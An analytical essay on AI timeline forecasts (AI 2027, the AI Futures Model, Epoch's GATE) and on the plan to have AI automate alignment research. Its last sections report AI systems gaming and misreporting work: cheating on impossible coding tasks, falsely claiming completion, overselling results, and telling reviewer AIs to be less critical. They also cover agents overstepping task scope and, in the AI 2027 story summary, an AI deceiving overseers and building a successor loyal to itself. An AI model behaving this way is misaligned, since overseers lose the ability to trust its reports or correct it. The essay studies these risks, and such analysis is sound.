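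The simpler of the model's two versions extends METR's trend in the length of task that AI can complete, called its time horizon, but requires success 80% of the time instead of half. The forecasters started from a horizon of 15 minutes and a doubling time of 4.5 months. They then had to guess how long a horizon a superhuman coder needs. Lifland guessed 10 years, and the other main forecaster, Nikola Jurkovic, guessed 1.5 months. They also had to guess the shape of the curve. They gave roughly equal weight to an exponential, which doubles at a steady pace, and a "superexponential" on which every doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. If a working year has 2,000 hours, the waiting times are as follows:

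| Curve | Months until a 1.5-month horizon | Months until a 10-year horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Exponential | 45 | 73 |
| Each doubling 10% shorter | 29 | 37 |

Lifland's requirement is 80 times as demanding as Jurkovic's. Meeting it takes more than two years longer on the exponential curve, but only eight months longer on the other curve. The model then shortened all these times, because AI that can do part of the research should speed up the rest.

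titotal's main objection was to the superexponential curve. If every doubling takes 10% less time, infinitely many doublings take only 45 months, so the time horizon becomes infinite at that point wherever it started. A Reddit user lowered the starting horizon from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds, and the simulation's most likely date for a superhuman coder was still in 2026, although the median moved to 2035. The forecasters had set the 10% without explaining it and had given it no uncertainty.

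titotal also ran the speedup formula backward. It implied that AI progress in 2025 was 66% faster than in 2022, whereas Jurkovic had estimated that AI tools made algorithmic progress only 3–30% faster. The other version of the model, which the forecasters preferred, supposedly began with a curve fitted to RE-Bench, a test of research engineering. But the code never used the fitted curve, only dates that the forecasters had supplied themselves. Finally, titotal drew six curves that arguably fit METR's 11 data points, if one accepts plausible excuses for ignoring some of them. They put the superhuman coder anywhere from 2026 to never.

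### What the team conceded

The AI Futures Project accepted several of these points in *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines model* and paid titotal $500. It traced the backward result largely to a bug, which by itself had made the model predict a superhuman coder nine months too early. The fixes, which included corrections from another critic, Peter Johnson, and a few of the team's own, moved the median in the time-horizon version from August 2027 to November 2029 with Lifland's parameters. The probability of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 fell from about 55% to about 30%.

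The team thought it should have given the superexponential curve more weight, not less. Horizons are relative to humans, so an AI that is better than humans at tasks of every length has an infinite horizon, which an exponential curve can't reach in finite time. The team also argued that very long tasks require much the same skills, so an AI that learns to do some of them should soon be able to do the rest.

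These arguments support faster growth at some point, but they don't show that it has started or that 10% is the right rate, so titotal's objection still holds on both points.

titotal also thought that nobody should base life decisions on such a model. Lifland replied that people can't avoid making decisions that depend on when advanced AI arrives. Someone who enters law school without thinking about AI has in effect assumed that it is far away. This is a good reason to use some estimate, though it doesn't make this particular estimate more reliable.

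### The December 2025 model

The replacement, the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), has three stages. The first ends with an Automated Coder, which can replace a company's entire coding staff. This stage still relies on METR's trend, but allows for changes in the growth of compute and staff, and for AI's own contribution to research.

The second stage ends with a Superhuman AI Researcher, which makes the human researchers obsolete too. To reach that point, AI needs what the team calls research taste, the ability to choose research directions, select experiments and learn from the results.

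In the third stage, AI improves itself until it reaches superintelligence. If taste improves faster than ideas get harder to find, each doubling of research speed takes less time than the last, even without more compute or better coding. This happens in 38% of the simulations with Lifland's parameters. In the median case, each doubling would take 20% longer than the last, but the company's compute also grows in the model, so AI may still reach superintelligence.

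With Lifland's median parameters, the new model predicts a superhuman coder in December 2031. The old model predicted January 2027 with superexponential growth and September 2028 with exponential growth, so the forecast has moved back by between three and five years. The team attributes about two of the five years to assuming that AI speeds up research less before it can do all the coding, and about one year each to revised parameters, slower growth in compute and staff, and the inclusion of compute for experiments.

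Part of the two years came from an unstated assumption in the old model that software progress never gets harder. Under that assumption, if AI permanently doubled the speed of research, software would improve twice as fast forever. The team wrote that it "didn't realize this implicit assumption". The old model also left out experimental compute, the input at the center of the dispute about a software explosion. The team said its views changed more because of improvements like these to the model than because of new evidence.

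Several newspapers reported the result as a retreat from a prediction of 2027. In *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026), the AI Futures Project objected that the newspapers had compared its old mode (the single most likely year) with a new median. The medians did move later, but by less than that comparison suggests. The table shows how the medians changed for AI that at least matches top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.

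| Forecast | Kokotajlo | Lifland | Main reasons for the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 | – |
| July–August 2025 | End of 2029 | 2033 | Corrections to the old model (Lifland) |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 | New model, and progress slower than in the story (Kokotajlo) |
| April 2026 | About 1.5 years sooner | About 1.5 years sooner | Faster growth in time horizons |
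| August 2026 | Little change | Little change | New methods gave similar dates |
| November 2026 | 35–65% chance before 2028 | 35–65% chance before 2028 | METR's study of Anthropic |

### Grading the story

In February, *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) compared the story's first months with what happened. Lifland and Kokotajlo estimated that the quantitative measures had moved at about 65% of the predicted pace, and in July they raised the preliminary figure to about 75%. They had predicted a score of 85% by mid-2025 on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing software bugs, and the best model reached 74.5%. OpenAI's annualized revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly above the predicted $18 billion.

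The overall grade depends on how one combines the measures. Averages over categories of prediction give 58–66%, whereas the individual predictions have a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. Time horizons grew 1.04 times as fast as in a central run of the original model, but only 0.66 times as fast as on the curve the team had published. titotal had complained that this curve did not come from the model.

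If progress continues at the graded 65% of the story's pace, takeoff begins about 32 months after publication instead of 21, in late 2027, and superintelligence arrives in mid-2029. Lifland and Kokotajlo also expected compute and staff to grow more slowly, and with that adjustment the takeoff runs from mid-2028 to mid-2030. But the grades cover a period in which AI did little of the research, so they hardly test the story's account of takeoff.

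### Which inputs move the date

The April revision shows how sensitive the model is to its inputs. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's forecast for the Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. They had shortened their estimates of the doubling time from 5.5 months to 4 and 4.5 months, respectively. Kokotajlo had also reduced the horizon that an Automated Coder needs from three years to one, because Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 was so impressive. With steady four-month doublings, that reduction alone moves the forecast about six months earlier.

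The forecast depends most on the input titotal criticized, which sets how much shorter each doubling is than the last. Thomas Kwa, who wrote METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), found that changing this input could move the forecast arrival of the Automated Coder from 2028 to 2049.

In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, reduced their dependence on it by adding two other methods. One extrapolates the revenue of the leading AI company. The other, which they preferred, uses coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up a company's software engineers. In its simple form, the amount by which uplift exceeds 1 doubles at a steady rate until it is large enough for an Automated Coder. Kokotajlo's median estimates were an uplift of 2 today, a doubling time of five months and a required uplift of 20. The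 excess has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months. The table changes one estimate at a time:

| Estimate changed | Months from August 2026 | Automated Coder arrives |
|---|---|---|
| None | 21 | Spring 2028 |
| Uplift today is 4 | 13 | Autumn 2027 |
| Uplift today is 1.04 | 44 | Spring 2030 |
| Doubling time is 3.5 months | 15 | Late 2027 |
| Required uplift is 32 | 25 | Autumn 2028 |

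The widest gap, of more than two and a half years, comes from disagreement about the size of today's uplift. Anthropic's employees reported an average uplift of 4 in a survey, while METR found 1.04 to 1.2 in a study and warned that its method probably understated the effect. Kokotajlo treated 1.04 as roughly a lower bound. A good measurement of current uplift would therefore improve the forecast more than most arguments about the future would.

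Kwa's model has eight parameters, compared with 33 in the AI Futures Model. If AI does a fraction f of research tasks in negligible time and humans concentrate on the rest, research labor is effectively multiplied by 1/(1 − f). Automating half the tasks doubles it, and automating 99% multiplies it by 100. Progress speeds up by less, because research also needs compute. If the rate of progress is proportional to labor^0.25, an exponent within Kwa's range, 100 times the labor makes progress about three times as fast.

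Kwa's median date for 99% automation is 2032, although the model leaves out superexponential growth and superhuman taste. Kwa concludes that any reasonable model predicts superhuman AI researchers before 2036 unless progress "hits a wall or is deliberately slowed". The exponent on labor has little effect on the date only because compute is also growing rapidly, by a factor of 2.6 a year until 2029. A slowdown that restricted compute would make the date depend more on that exponent.

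### The November 2026 update

METR's study of Anthropic, described in the previous section, led the team to change its forecast again within three months. According to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), Anthropic's combined benchmark score rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. When METR varied its assumptions about how hard the tests were, the range was 1.1 to 2.9.

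METR guessed that AI accounted for 80% of the acceleration. From that figure, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, calculated that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of about 1.7, which put reality five months ahead of the story. With an exponent of 0.25, a 1.7-fold speedup takes about eight times the research labor, so AI would have to be doing about 88% of research tasks. Kwa's estimate of that share for January was 25–50%.

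Everyone who wrote the update now expects a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027, "assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown". Simple extrapolations gave dates between July 2027 and mid-2028. The team also selected the runs of its main model in which AI speeds up progress by a factor of 1.7 by November 2026, and their median was February 2027. That date deserves less trust because, even with Kokotajlo's parameters, the most aggressive, the model had assigned a probability below 4% to an acceleration that large. Such a low probability suggests that something is probably wrong with the model, and selecting its most extreme runs doesn't fix that. The team looked for the error and reached no firm conclusion.

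The 1.7 figure is also uncertain. If AI caused only half of the acceleration, it would be 1.45, and Tadepalli puts AI's share lower still. Several of the extrapolations use data from Anthropic alone, so they are not independent checks. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) thought the team had moved in the right direction but put the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 at somewhat less than 50%.

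### The two endings of *AI 2027*

In the story, OpenBrain's researchers find evidence in late 2027 that their newest system, Agent-4, is misaligned, and a small committee of company leaders and officials must decide whether to keep using it. In the race ending they keep using it, because China is close behind. Agent-4 builds a successor loyal to itself, and the AIs eventually kill nearly everyone. In the slowdown ending the committee restricts Agent-4 and brings in outside researchers, who catch it deceiving them. OpenBrain shuts it down and trains new systems whose written reasoning humans can read. In 2028 the company has a superintelligence that does what its overseers want.

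Kokotajlo and colleagues wrote the race ending first, then added the other ending to show a more hopeful outcome from roughly the same premises. To get there, they had to suppose that researchers find alignment methods within months that nobody has found in years, and that these methods keep working when the systems become much smarter than the people checking them. They also had to suppose that keeping the systems' reasoning readable reduces their capability so little that OpenBrain stays ahead of its rivals. They say openly that this ending makes optimistic assumptions about alignment.

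The two endings therefore differ in both the committee's decision and whether alignment succeeds. In one, OpenBrain races and alignment fails, and in the other, it slows down and alignment succeeds. AI 2027 has no ending in which OpenBrain slows down and alignment fails anyway, or in which it races and alignment succeeds. If alignment succeeds with probability q after a slowdown and r without one, the slowdown adds q − r to the chance of success. The two endings make this difference look like 1 − 0. If a few months of research would raise the chance from 10% to 20%, slowing down could still be well worth it, but in most cases it would not lead to the hopeful ending.

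Even in that ending, the alignment researchers don't solve the concentration of power. As Astral Codex Ten describes it, a small group of technology executives and government officials ends up in power, though they are too divided to be "crushingly dictatorial".

### Using the forecast to decide about a slowdown

A forecast that supposes nobody slows down can help someone decide whether to slow down, even though their decision could make the supposition false. They have to compare what happens with and without a slowdown, and the forecast describes what happens without one. Doctors do something similar when they tell a patient how a disease will progress without treatment.

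Forgetting that a forecast assumes no slowdown can lead to a serious mistake. Suppose a Superhuman AI Researcher has a 60% chance of arriving in 2027 if nobody slows down and a 10% chance if governments do. If a slowdown is 40% likely, the overall probability of arrival is 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.40. An official who sees only this overall probability may decide that the danger is too small to justify a slowdown. But it is below 60% only because governments might slow down, and if they decide not to, it rises to 60%. The official should instead compare the 60% chance without a slowdown to the 10% chance with one.

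The team was unclear until August 2026 about whether its forecasts assumed no slowdown. Lifland and colleagues then admitted that their supplementary materials had implied an adjustment for slowdowns, although some of the forecasters had explicitly assumed there would be none. They decided that future forecasts would assume development goes "as fast as is technically feasible". Earlier medians don't all rest on the same assumption, so small changes between them may mean little.

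The forecast also imposes the condition that no one slows down, rather than treating it as something we learn about the world. This matters because if people in 2028 find that nobody slowed down, one likely reason is that AI never became alarming enough to make anyone do so. AI may therefore have advanced more slowly, on average, in worlds where nobody slowed down. A decision-maker needs the forecast with the condition imposed, because the question is what would happen if governments and companies chose not to act on the evidence they have.

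The forecast still covers only one side of the comparison. The other side depends on how much a particular policy would delay AI and what people would do with the time. The August version of the model simulates the leading company's training run, partly so that the team can estimate the effect of policies that restrict compute. In November, Lifland and colleagues called for an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement, which they had already set out in AI 2040: Plan A. To support this, they also claimed that companies are not on track to align a Superhuman AI Researcher and that China could probably steal the recipe for training one. Someone who accepts their dates but rejects the first claim might reasonably oppose the pause.

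The dispute over whether 2027 is more likely than not may matter less than it seems. Suppose an unnecessary pause does a tenth as much harm as a necessary one does good. A pause is then worthwhile if the probability that it is necessary exceeds 1/11, or about 9%, and Lifland's and Mowshowitz's estimates are both far above that. But the benefit of a necessary pause depends on whether researchers could use the time to make AI safer. If they almost certainly could not, the benefit shrinks and the threshold rises, possibly above both estimates.

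## Economy-wide models: supposing away accidents, regulation and superhuman ability

The AI Futures Project mostly forecasts what will happen inside AI companies. Other researchers model the whole economy to estimate how fast AI would take over work and how much growth would follow. Their models are usually compute-centered. Spending on chips and research increases the compute available for AI, more compute produces AI that can do a larger share of human tasks, and the extra labor raises output. Part of that output pays for more chips and research, and the cycle repeats. The cycle leaves out disasters caused by AI and government bans on using it.

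### Davidson's takeoff model

Davidson published an influential early version in 2023. Its two main inputs were the compute needed to train an AI that can do all cognitive work (Davidson's best guess was 10^36 operations) and the ratio of that amount to the compute needed for an AI that can do 20% of it (about 10,000). The model also projected improvements in chips and algorithms, and it supposed that investors would start spending far more once AI could do 6% of cognitive work. Its main result was that AI would take only about three years to go from doing 20% of cognitive work to doing all of it.

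A critic who worked through the code raised the compute needed for the hardest tasks by a factor of 1,000 and left the requirement for 20% automation unchanged. This should have either delayed the early stages of automation or had no effect on them, but investors in the model recognized AI's potential about two and a half years sooner.

The cause was a formula that derived the training requirement for every share of tasks from the two main inputs. The wider the gap between the requirements for 20% and 100% of tasks, the further the requirement for 5% fell below the requirement for 20%. With the original inputs, AI could do 5% of tasks after about 10^30.6 operations of training. When the final tasks were assumed to be harder, that requirement fell to 10^29.5, about a twelfth as much. This drop was an unstated effect of the formula that nobody had argued for, and it affected when the model's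 investment boom began.

### From spending to effective compute

Epoch AI, a research institute that studies trends in AI, released a more detailed model called *GATE* (Erdil, Potlogea and colleagues, 2025). Its central quantity is effective compute, which is the amount of computing multiplied by the efficiency of the software.

Money can increase effective compute in three ways: by buying chips, by improving chip designs and by improving algorithms. Better algorithms help every installed chip, while a better design helps only when someone buys the new chips. In GATE, the cost of buying chips rises roughly with the fourth power of the pace at high rates of expansion. About 30% of the chip stock wears out each year. By default, GATE caps chips at 100,000 times their 2025 efficiency per dollar and software at 10,000 times.

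Software efficiency, S, grows at a rate proportional to

S^(−0.32) × I^0.14,

where I is annual spending on software research. Doubling the spending speeds up progress by 10%, and each doubling of efficiency slows it by 20%, even before software nears its ceiling. The research input is money, so the ability of the AI that does the research appears nowhere in the equation.

### From effective compute to automated tasks

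GATE arranges all economically useful tasks in order of difficulty. AI can do 10% of them at the start. Once training compute passes a threshold, the share rises linearly with the logarithm of compute until it reaches 100%. By default, full automation requires 10^36.5 effective operations, a figure taken from earlier estimates based on the human brain and on evolution, with a plausible range of 10^33 to 10^41. With the defaults, the threshold is about 10^30.6, and each tenfold increase beyond it automates another 15% of tasks. Letting an AI think for longer on a hard task can substitute for a training run up to about 300 times larger.

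This straight line avoids the odd result in Davidson's model. With it, raising the requirement for full automation while keeping the threshold fixed lowers the automated share at every level of compute between the two. But the line is still a guess about how difficulty is distributed, and Epoch AI lists the line's two endpoints among the parameters that matter most.

AI that can do a task also needs compute to run. Under GATE's default settings, the compute available for running AI in 2025 would have supplied ten trillion "digital workers" on the easiest task but 10,000 on the hardest. A planner therefore has to divide compute between training AI that can do more tasks and running more copies of existing AI.

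### From automation to growth

Output in GATE depends on effective labor and ordinary capital:

Y = A × E^0.65 × K^0.35

E is effective labor, K is capital such as buildings and machines, and A is a constant. Effective labor combines human and digital work across all tasks, using the elasticity of substitution of about 0.6 that Tadepalli borrowed, so the tasks AI can't do limit the total, which economists call a Baumol effect. By default, people in the model whose tasks AI takes over move immediately to the remaining tasks.

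The equation for effective labor shows how strong this effect is. Suppose digital labor is unlimited on the automated tasks. Effective labor, as a multiple of what humans alone would supply, then has these upper limits:

| Share of tasks automated | Workers move freely | Workers can't change tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 2.5 | 1.7 |
| 50% | 5.8 | 2.9 |
| 70% | 21 | 6.4 |
| 90% | 345 | 35 |

In GATE, automating half of all tasks can give the economy nearly six times as much effective labor, so growth can accelerate long before full automation.

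In Erdil and colleagues' model, a single planner divides world output among consumption, chips, research and ordinary capital to maximize the discounted value of an average household's consumption. In the default version, the planner also knows in advance how automation will unfold. Erdil and colleagues chose this setup to keep the model solvable and to avoid guessing how AI markets will be organized. The setup also leaves out rival companies, governments and voters, so nobody in the model has a reason to obstruct the plan.

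### What the simulations predict

Epoch AI's announcement, also titled *GATE* (2025), reported growth during automation of 2 to 20 times the historical average of about 3% a year. *AI and explosive growth redux* (Potlogea and Ho, 2025) reported that world output grows by 23% in 2027 in the default run. Growth may exceed 20% a year when AI can do 30% of tasks, but AI must be able to do 50–70% of tasks for growth to exceed 30% a year, a common threshold for "explosive" growth.

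The hosts of a podcast episode, *Techno-prophets try macroeconomics*, "practically" fell out of their chairs at the 23% figure. Potlogea and Ho themselves consider it extremely unlikely. It also can't be tested in 2027, because it assumes that a planner spends about $25 trillion on AI in 2025, or 24% of world output, and actual spending was far lower.

Three optional additions make the model less aggressive:

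- an "R&D wedge" represents developers who invest too little because others capture much of the benefit;
- investors are uncertain how many tasks AI will ever be able to do;
- workers can't change tasks.

With all three, growth is 12% a year when AI can do 40% of tasks, about the peak rate of the fast-growing East Asian economies last century. Growth still becomes explosive around full automation. The wedge alone hardly changes initial investment, but the wedge and the uncertainty together reduce it from 24% of world output to about 15%.

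These runs are a useful test of some economic objections. The economist Daron Acemoglu expects AI to add less than 2% to US output over ten years, and Potlogea and Ho can reply that a fairly standard growth model gives far more, even with substantial bottlenecks. But the runs are a more limited test than they seem, because even when investors in GATE doubt that full automation is possible, it is still possible in the model. The true maximum level of automation is set to the highest level investors consider possible, which is 100% in these runs, so their doubts delay investment and then turn out to be wrong. A user can set a lower maximum, but the reported run with uncertain investors doesn't use one.

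### What the model leaves out

Erdil and colleagues discuss the limitations at length, and Epoch AI's other publications add a few. The table combines these with some that the paper doesn't list. The last column shows how adding each missing factor would probably change forecast growth.

| Missing factor | Acknowledged by Epoch AI? | Effect on growth |
|---|---|---|
| AI improving technology outside AI and chips | Yes | Higher |
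| Valuable tasks beyond human ability | Yes, in the documentation | Higher |
| Robots needed for physical work | Yes | Lower |
| Shortages of training data | Yes | Lower |
| Competition and market power | Yes | Unclear |
| Rules that reserve occupations for humans | Yes | Lower |
| Political resistance to AI | No | Lower |
| Accidents and misaligned AI | Not among the paper's limitations | Lower |

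The paper discusses regulation in two places. Among the limitations, it mentions rules that might prevent the automation of occupations such as lawyer and judge. Elsewhere, it says that users can add a cap on training runs or a tax on hardware to the model. Users have to choose the policy and its date themselves, because events in the model can't trigger one.

A cap could matter much more than the three additions. With the default settings, a permanent cap of 10^30 effective operations would hold automation at about 39% of tasks. Effective labor could then never exceed about 3.6 times human labor, so the model would produce only a one-time gain. Growth would eventually fall to 0.25% a year, the assumed population growth rate, because GATE has no other lasting source of growth. If the cap instead applied to raw operations, better algorithms could gradually undo it, and the model could still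 produce a boom. At the assumed software ceiling, a run of 10^30 raw operations would be worth 10^34 effective ones, and longer thinking would make up the remaining factor of 300.

In *On not feeling the AGI*, Mowshowitz worried most about the missing regulatory, legal and social frictions, because they determine what to expect if there is no takeoff. This seems right, since rules about who may practice law might soon matter little in a takeoff but could account for much of the delay in a slower transition.

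The economist Ben Golub, who reviewed GATE for Epoch AI, pointed out that AI research can have harmful side effects, including political instability and the loss of control of weapons and biohazards, as well as beneficial ones. Companies take neither kind fully into account, so it is not obvious that they invest too little, and slowing down "may be socially good". The R&D wedge represents only the beneficial side effects, so it always implies that society would gain from more research.

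Potlogea and Ho mention harmful side effects once, in a parenthesis to their conclusion that the world may be investing too little in AI. They should have discussed these effects further, because the conclusion depends on them. A planner in a model without accidents will want to invest more in AI than people who could cause one.

### Superhuman ability

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher at Redwood Research, made the opposite objection in a review that Epoch AI published as *Comments from Ryan*. Greenblatt wrote that the model's assumptions were "effectively equivalent to ignoring superhuman performance". Even its 95th-percentile scenario was much less aggressive than the takeoff Greenblatt considered most typical. Greenblatt spent about three hours on the review, skimmed parts of the paper, and was unsure how the model treated some questions.

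The equations largely support the objection. In GATE, compute can supply far more digital workers than there are people, but those workers can't do better work than humans. Once AI can do every human task, further training has no use, so the planner stops it. Epoch AI concedes that this is unrealistic and that the model probably makes poor predictions close to and after full automation.

Greenblatt also asked how the model handles AI that becomes better at research or finds faster ways to build chip factories. In the model, more capable AI has no direct effect on research or on how fast factories are built. It makes the world richer, and the planner can spend some of that wealth on research, but the returns diminish quickly. At a given level of software efficiency, making progress ten times as fast would take about 14 million times the spending. Starting from the assumed $5 billion a year,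 that is more than 600 times current world output. Leaving out AI's direct effect on research therefore all but rules out a software intelligence explosion, whatever the elasticity between researchers and compute.

Potlogea and Ho accept this point, though they do not mention Greenblatt. They say a software intelligence explosion as people usually describe it is "not possible in GATE", because software could improve that fast only if the whole economy grew by something like 1,000% a year. They count this among several ways the model may be too conservative.

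How much the omission matters depends on what superhuman AI could build. Greenblatt mentioned nanotechnology that might bypass the existing chip industry. In July 2026, Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* summarized an argument by JS Denain and Anson Ho that predictions of this kind often consider how capable the AI will be but neglect how hard the technology is to build. Their argument is a good reason not to assume an enormous effect, but it doesn't justify assuming zero effect, as GATE does.

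### Why opposite errors need not cancel

Potlogea and Ho say that criticism of GATE "comes from both directions", and they offer this as a reason to take its results seriously. Skeptics say the model omits bottlenecks, while some AI researchers say it omits accelerations. Criticism from both sides does not by itself show that the truth lies near the model's forecast.

But we can't infer the size of an error from its direction. If superhuman ability would add 30 percentage points to growth and regulation would subtract two, the forecast is far too low, even though the two omissions bias it in opposite directions. GATE's forecast would be a minimum if everything it omits would raise growth, or a maximum if everything it omits would lower growth. Because it omits factors of both kinds, we can't treat its forecast as either.

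Even errors of equal size may occur at different times. Suppose a model predicts 20% growth every year for a decade, but regulation actually holds growth to 3% for five years, and then superhuman AI raises it to 40% for the next five. Output multiplies by about 6.2 in both cases, so the forecast for the whole decade is almost exactly right, even though the growth forecast for each year is off by 17 or 20 percentage points. A government that relied on it would prepare for mass unemployment too early and for the later acceleration too late.

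Each omission also adds uncertainty to the forecast. Suppose one omission raises growth by ten points on average and another lowers it by ten, each with a standard deviation of ten points. The average shifts cancel, but if the two are independent, their combined standard deviation is about 14 points. Someone who learns of the second omission should therefore become less confident in the forecast, even though its central value returns to where it began.

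The omissions are probably not independent. More capable AI could do more damage if it were misaligned, and it would give governments more reason to restrict it. If restrictions tightened in step with ability, the errors from leaving out regulation and superhuman ability might roughly offset each other, but showing this would require an argument about how governments behave. If an accident came first, it could wipe out the gains from superhuman ability along with much else, and adjusting a growth rate wouldn't describe that well. Whether the possible growth is worth a risk of extinction is a separate question, and it can't be settled with a model that leaves extinction out.

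GATE can still be used to challenge confident skeptics. Suppose someone thinks growth above 30% a year has less than a 1% chance of occurring this century, but grants that it would be at least 50% likely if GATE's assumptions were roughly true. That person must think the assumptions have less than a 2% chance of being roughly true, since 0.5 × 0.02 = 0.01. Few people could defend a figure that low, given all the ways AI might remain controllable and legal. If the assumptions are 20% likely to hold, such growth is at least 10% likely, but the other 80% of cases could bring anything from a much faster boom to no boom.

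## Using AI to align AI: supposing the first helpers can be trusted

GATE leaves out the possibility that AI systems won't do what their developers want. The companies that build these systems have to address it, and a leading proposal is to have AI do much of the alignment research.

OpenAI announced the best-known version of this plan in *Introducing Superalignment* (July 2023). It explained that existing alignment methods rely on people to judge what an AI does, and that people won't be able to judge systems much smarter than themselves. The company therefore wanted to build "a roughly human-level automated alignment researcher", run it on vast amounts of compute, and use it to align stronger systems step by step. It gave the project four years and 20% of the compute it had already secured.

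The new team would first have to align the automated researcher. It planned to have AI help people evaluate the work of other AI, an approach called scalable oversight. It also planned to automate the search for bad behavior and to deliberately train misaligned models to see whether its tests caught them. A footnote named some assumptions that could fail, including that models would generalize well after deployment and would be unable to detect and undermine supervision. OpenAI dissolved the team in 2024, with more than half of the four years left, according to *OpenAI just dissolved the team responsible for AGI mission safety* (Çıtak, 2026).

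The plan continued after the team ended. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* reported that the company now had an automated "research intern", which can do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028 and expects it to work on alignment too, but says it does not yet know how to get safely from there to aligned AI that fully improves itself. Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures* gives a similar reason for automating alignment research, to let safety research keep pace as AI begins to build itself.

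### A chain of handovers

Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think*, describe the plan as a chain. Agent 0 helps people align Agent 1 and assess whether it is safe. Agent 1 then does the same for Agent 2, and so on up to superintelligence. The hope is that each step is small enough for the current agent to manage. The chain rests on four stipulations:

- The first systems do honest work. If they don't, they could sabotage the research on their successors.
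- People can tell good alignment research from bad. If they can't, they may deploy a dangerous system because of an honest mistake.
- There is enough time between the first capable helpers and the first dangerous systems. Otherwise even excellent research comes too late.
- Methods that work on weaker systems also work on stronger ones. If they don't, success with Agent 1 is little reason to trust Agent 2.

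Small risks add up along a chain of handovers. If each of ten independent handovers has a 95% chance of success, the chance that all ten succeed is only about 60%. For a 90% chance that all ten succeed, each needs to be about 99% reliable.

How much harm a failure does depends on whether anyone notices it. If researchers fail to find a way to align the next system and know it, the company can stop, but if they wrongly think they have found one, the company deploys a misaligned system. In the break-even formula, a plan that gains 10 if it succeeds and loses 10 if it fails needs a 50% chance of success, but a plan that loses 1,000 needs 99%. A company that would really stop can therefore reasonably try a plan that will probably fail, as long as it can recognize failure.

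### The case for building a helper first

The most careful defense of the plan is Carlsmith's *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), which compares two routes to aligning superintelligence. On the direct route, humans work out how to do it by themselves. On the indirect route, they first build AI that can safely do alignment research as well as top human experts, and it helps them with the rest. Building this helper can't be harder than building an aligned superintelligence, because an aligned superintelligence would itself be such a helper. So the indirect route is possible whenever the direct one is, and may be possible even when it isn't. AIs would also do the research faster than humans, and it would be much easier to add more of them.

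This is a good argument about what is possible, but it doesn't show that a company could take the indirect route safely. The company would be using a new method on a problem of unknown difficulty, and might not get another chance if it failed with superintelligence. Carlsmith agrees that failure is "worryingly plausible" and defends the plan partly because the alternatives look no better. Those are to hope that alignment is easy or that AI develops slowly, to sustain a global pause, or to learn quickly how to emulate human brains so that the emulations can do the research.

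OpenAI's announcement, to which Leopold Aschenbrenner contributed, was more optimistic. It called superintelligence alignment "fundamentally a machine learning problem" and said researchers could study it by experimenting on existing models, using increasingly useful measures of progress. Three years later, researchers have run many more such experiments, and the results support some parts of the plan much better than others.

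### Whether the helpers do honest work

The worst case is a helper that schemes, meaning it strategically pursues a hidden objective. Carlsmith thinks it quite unlikely that the models of 2025 were scheming. If AI can do expert research soon, the first systems to do so will probably resemble those models, so they may not scheme either. If they would scheme by default, developers could try to detect and prevent the scheming, or use systems that lack long-term goals. As a temporary last resort, developers could use schemers only for work that people can check very thoroughly.

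But an AI can misreport its work without scheming. Bowkis and colleagues cite the companies' own tests on impossible coding tasks, in which Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat 45% of the time and GPT-5.5 falsely said it had finished in 29% of samples. These rates would be lower on ordinary tasks, but some problems in alignment research may also have no solution that the AI can find.

Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* describes similar behavior in longer projects. AI systems sometimes write up their work so persuasively that reviewers believe the AIs accomplished something they didn't. Occasionally this happens even when the reviewer was told to look for the exact kind of cheating that occurred. When an AI recruits other AIs to review its work, it sometimes gives them instructions that make the review less critical.

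Some newer models behave better. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* describes a test based on an incident involving Hugging Face, in which OpenAI's agents acted outside the scope of their task. The test gives a model a difficult or impossible task and measures whether it oversteps its limits. Without safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol overstepped them in 48% of cases and GPT-6 Astra in none.

But that test measures whether a model stays within its limits, not whether it reports its work accurately. If an AI overstates what it did in everyday programming, someone will probably notice eventually. In alignment research, the overstated work might be a safety test, which would make the next model look safer than anyone had shown it to be.

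### Whether people can recognize good alignment research

Carlsmith divides research into three kinds according to how people evaluate it. Some research improves a number, such as the rate at which a model deceives its users. Some resembles ordinary science, in which people can test an interpretation with another experiment. Conceptual research can't be settled by a number or an experiment, so people can only think and argue about it. It includes theories of how AI might go wrong and overall strategies, such as the one Google DeepMind published in 2025. People have a weak record of evaluating such work, as long disagreements in philosophy and politics show.

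Carlsmith proposes automating experimental alignment research first. Huge numbers of automated researchers could then test ways of checking conceptual work, for example by studying how well scalable oversight performs or what interpretability tools reveal about a model's reasoning. Carlsmith also takes some comfort from commercial incentives. Companies need reliable ways to evaluate AI's work in biology, business and AI research, and some of these methods should help with alignment too.

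A reader of *Can we safely automate alignment research?* objected that companies can ultimately judge research that makes AI more capable by objective measures such as revenue, and can recover from failed attempts. But they can judge alignment only through fallible human opinion, and may not be able to recover if they get it wrong. This seems right, and it suggests that commercial pressure will mostly improve evaluation where mistakes eventually cost money.

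Bowkis and colleagues think that even experimental alignment research depends on judgments that people make badly. Because nobody can safely release a dangerous AI to see whether it misbehaves, researchers have to study substitutes, such as honesty tests or weaker models with deliberate flaws, and then decide what the results imply about the real system. If developers train the AIs doing this research to win human approval, the errors that remain will tend to be the ones human reviewers miss. The AIs may also make kinds of errors that people don't look for, such as naming a file "scheming_test.py", which could reveal the test's purpose to the model taking it.

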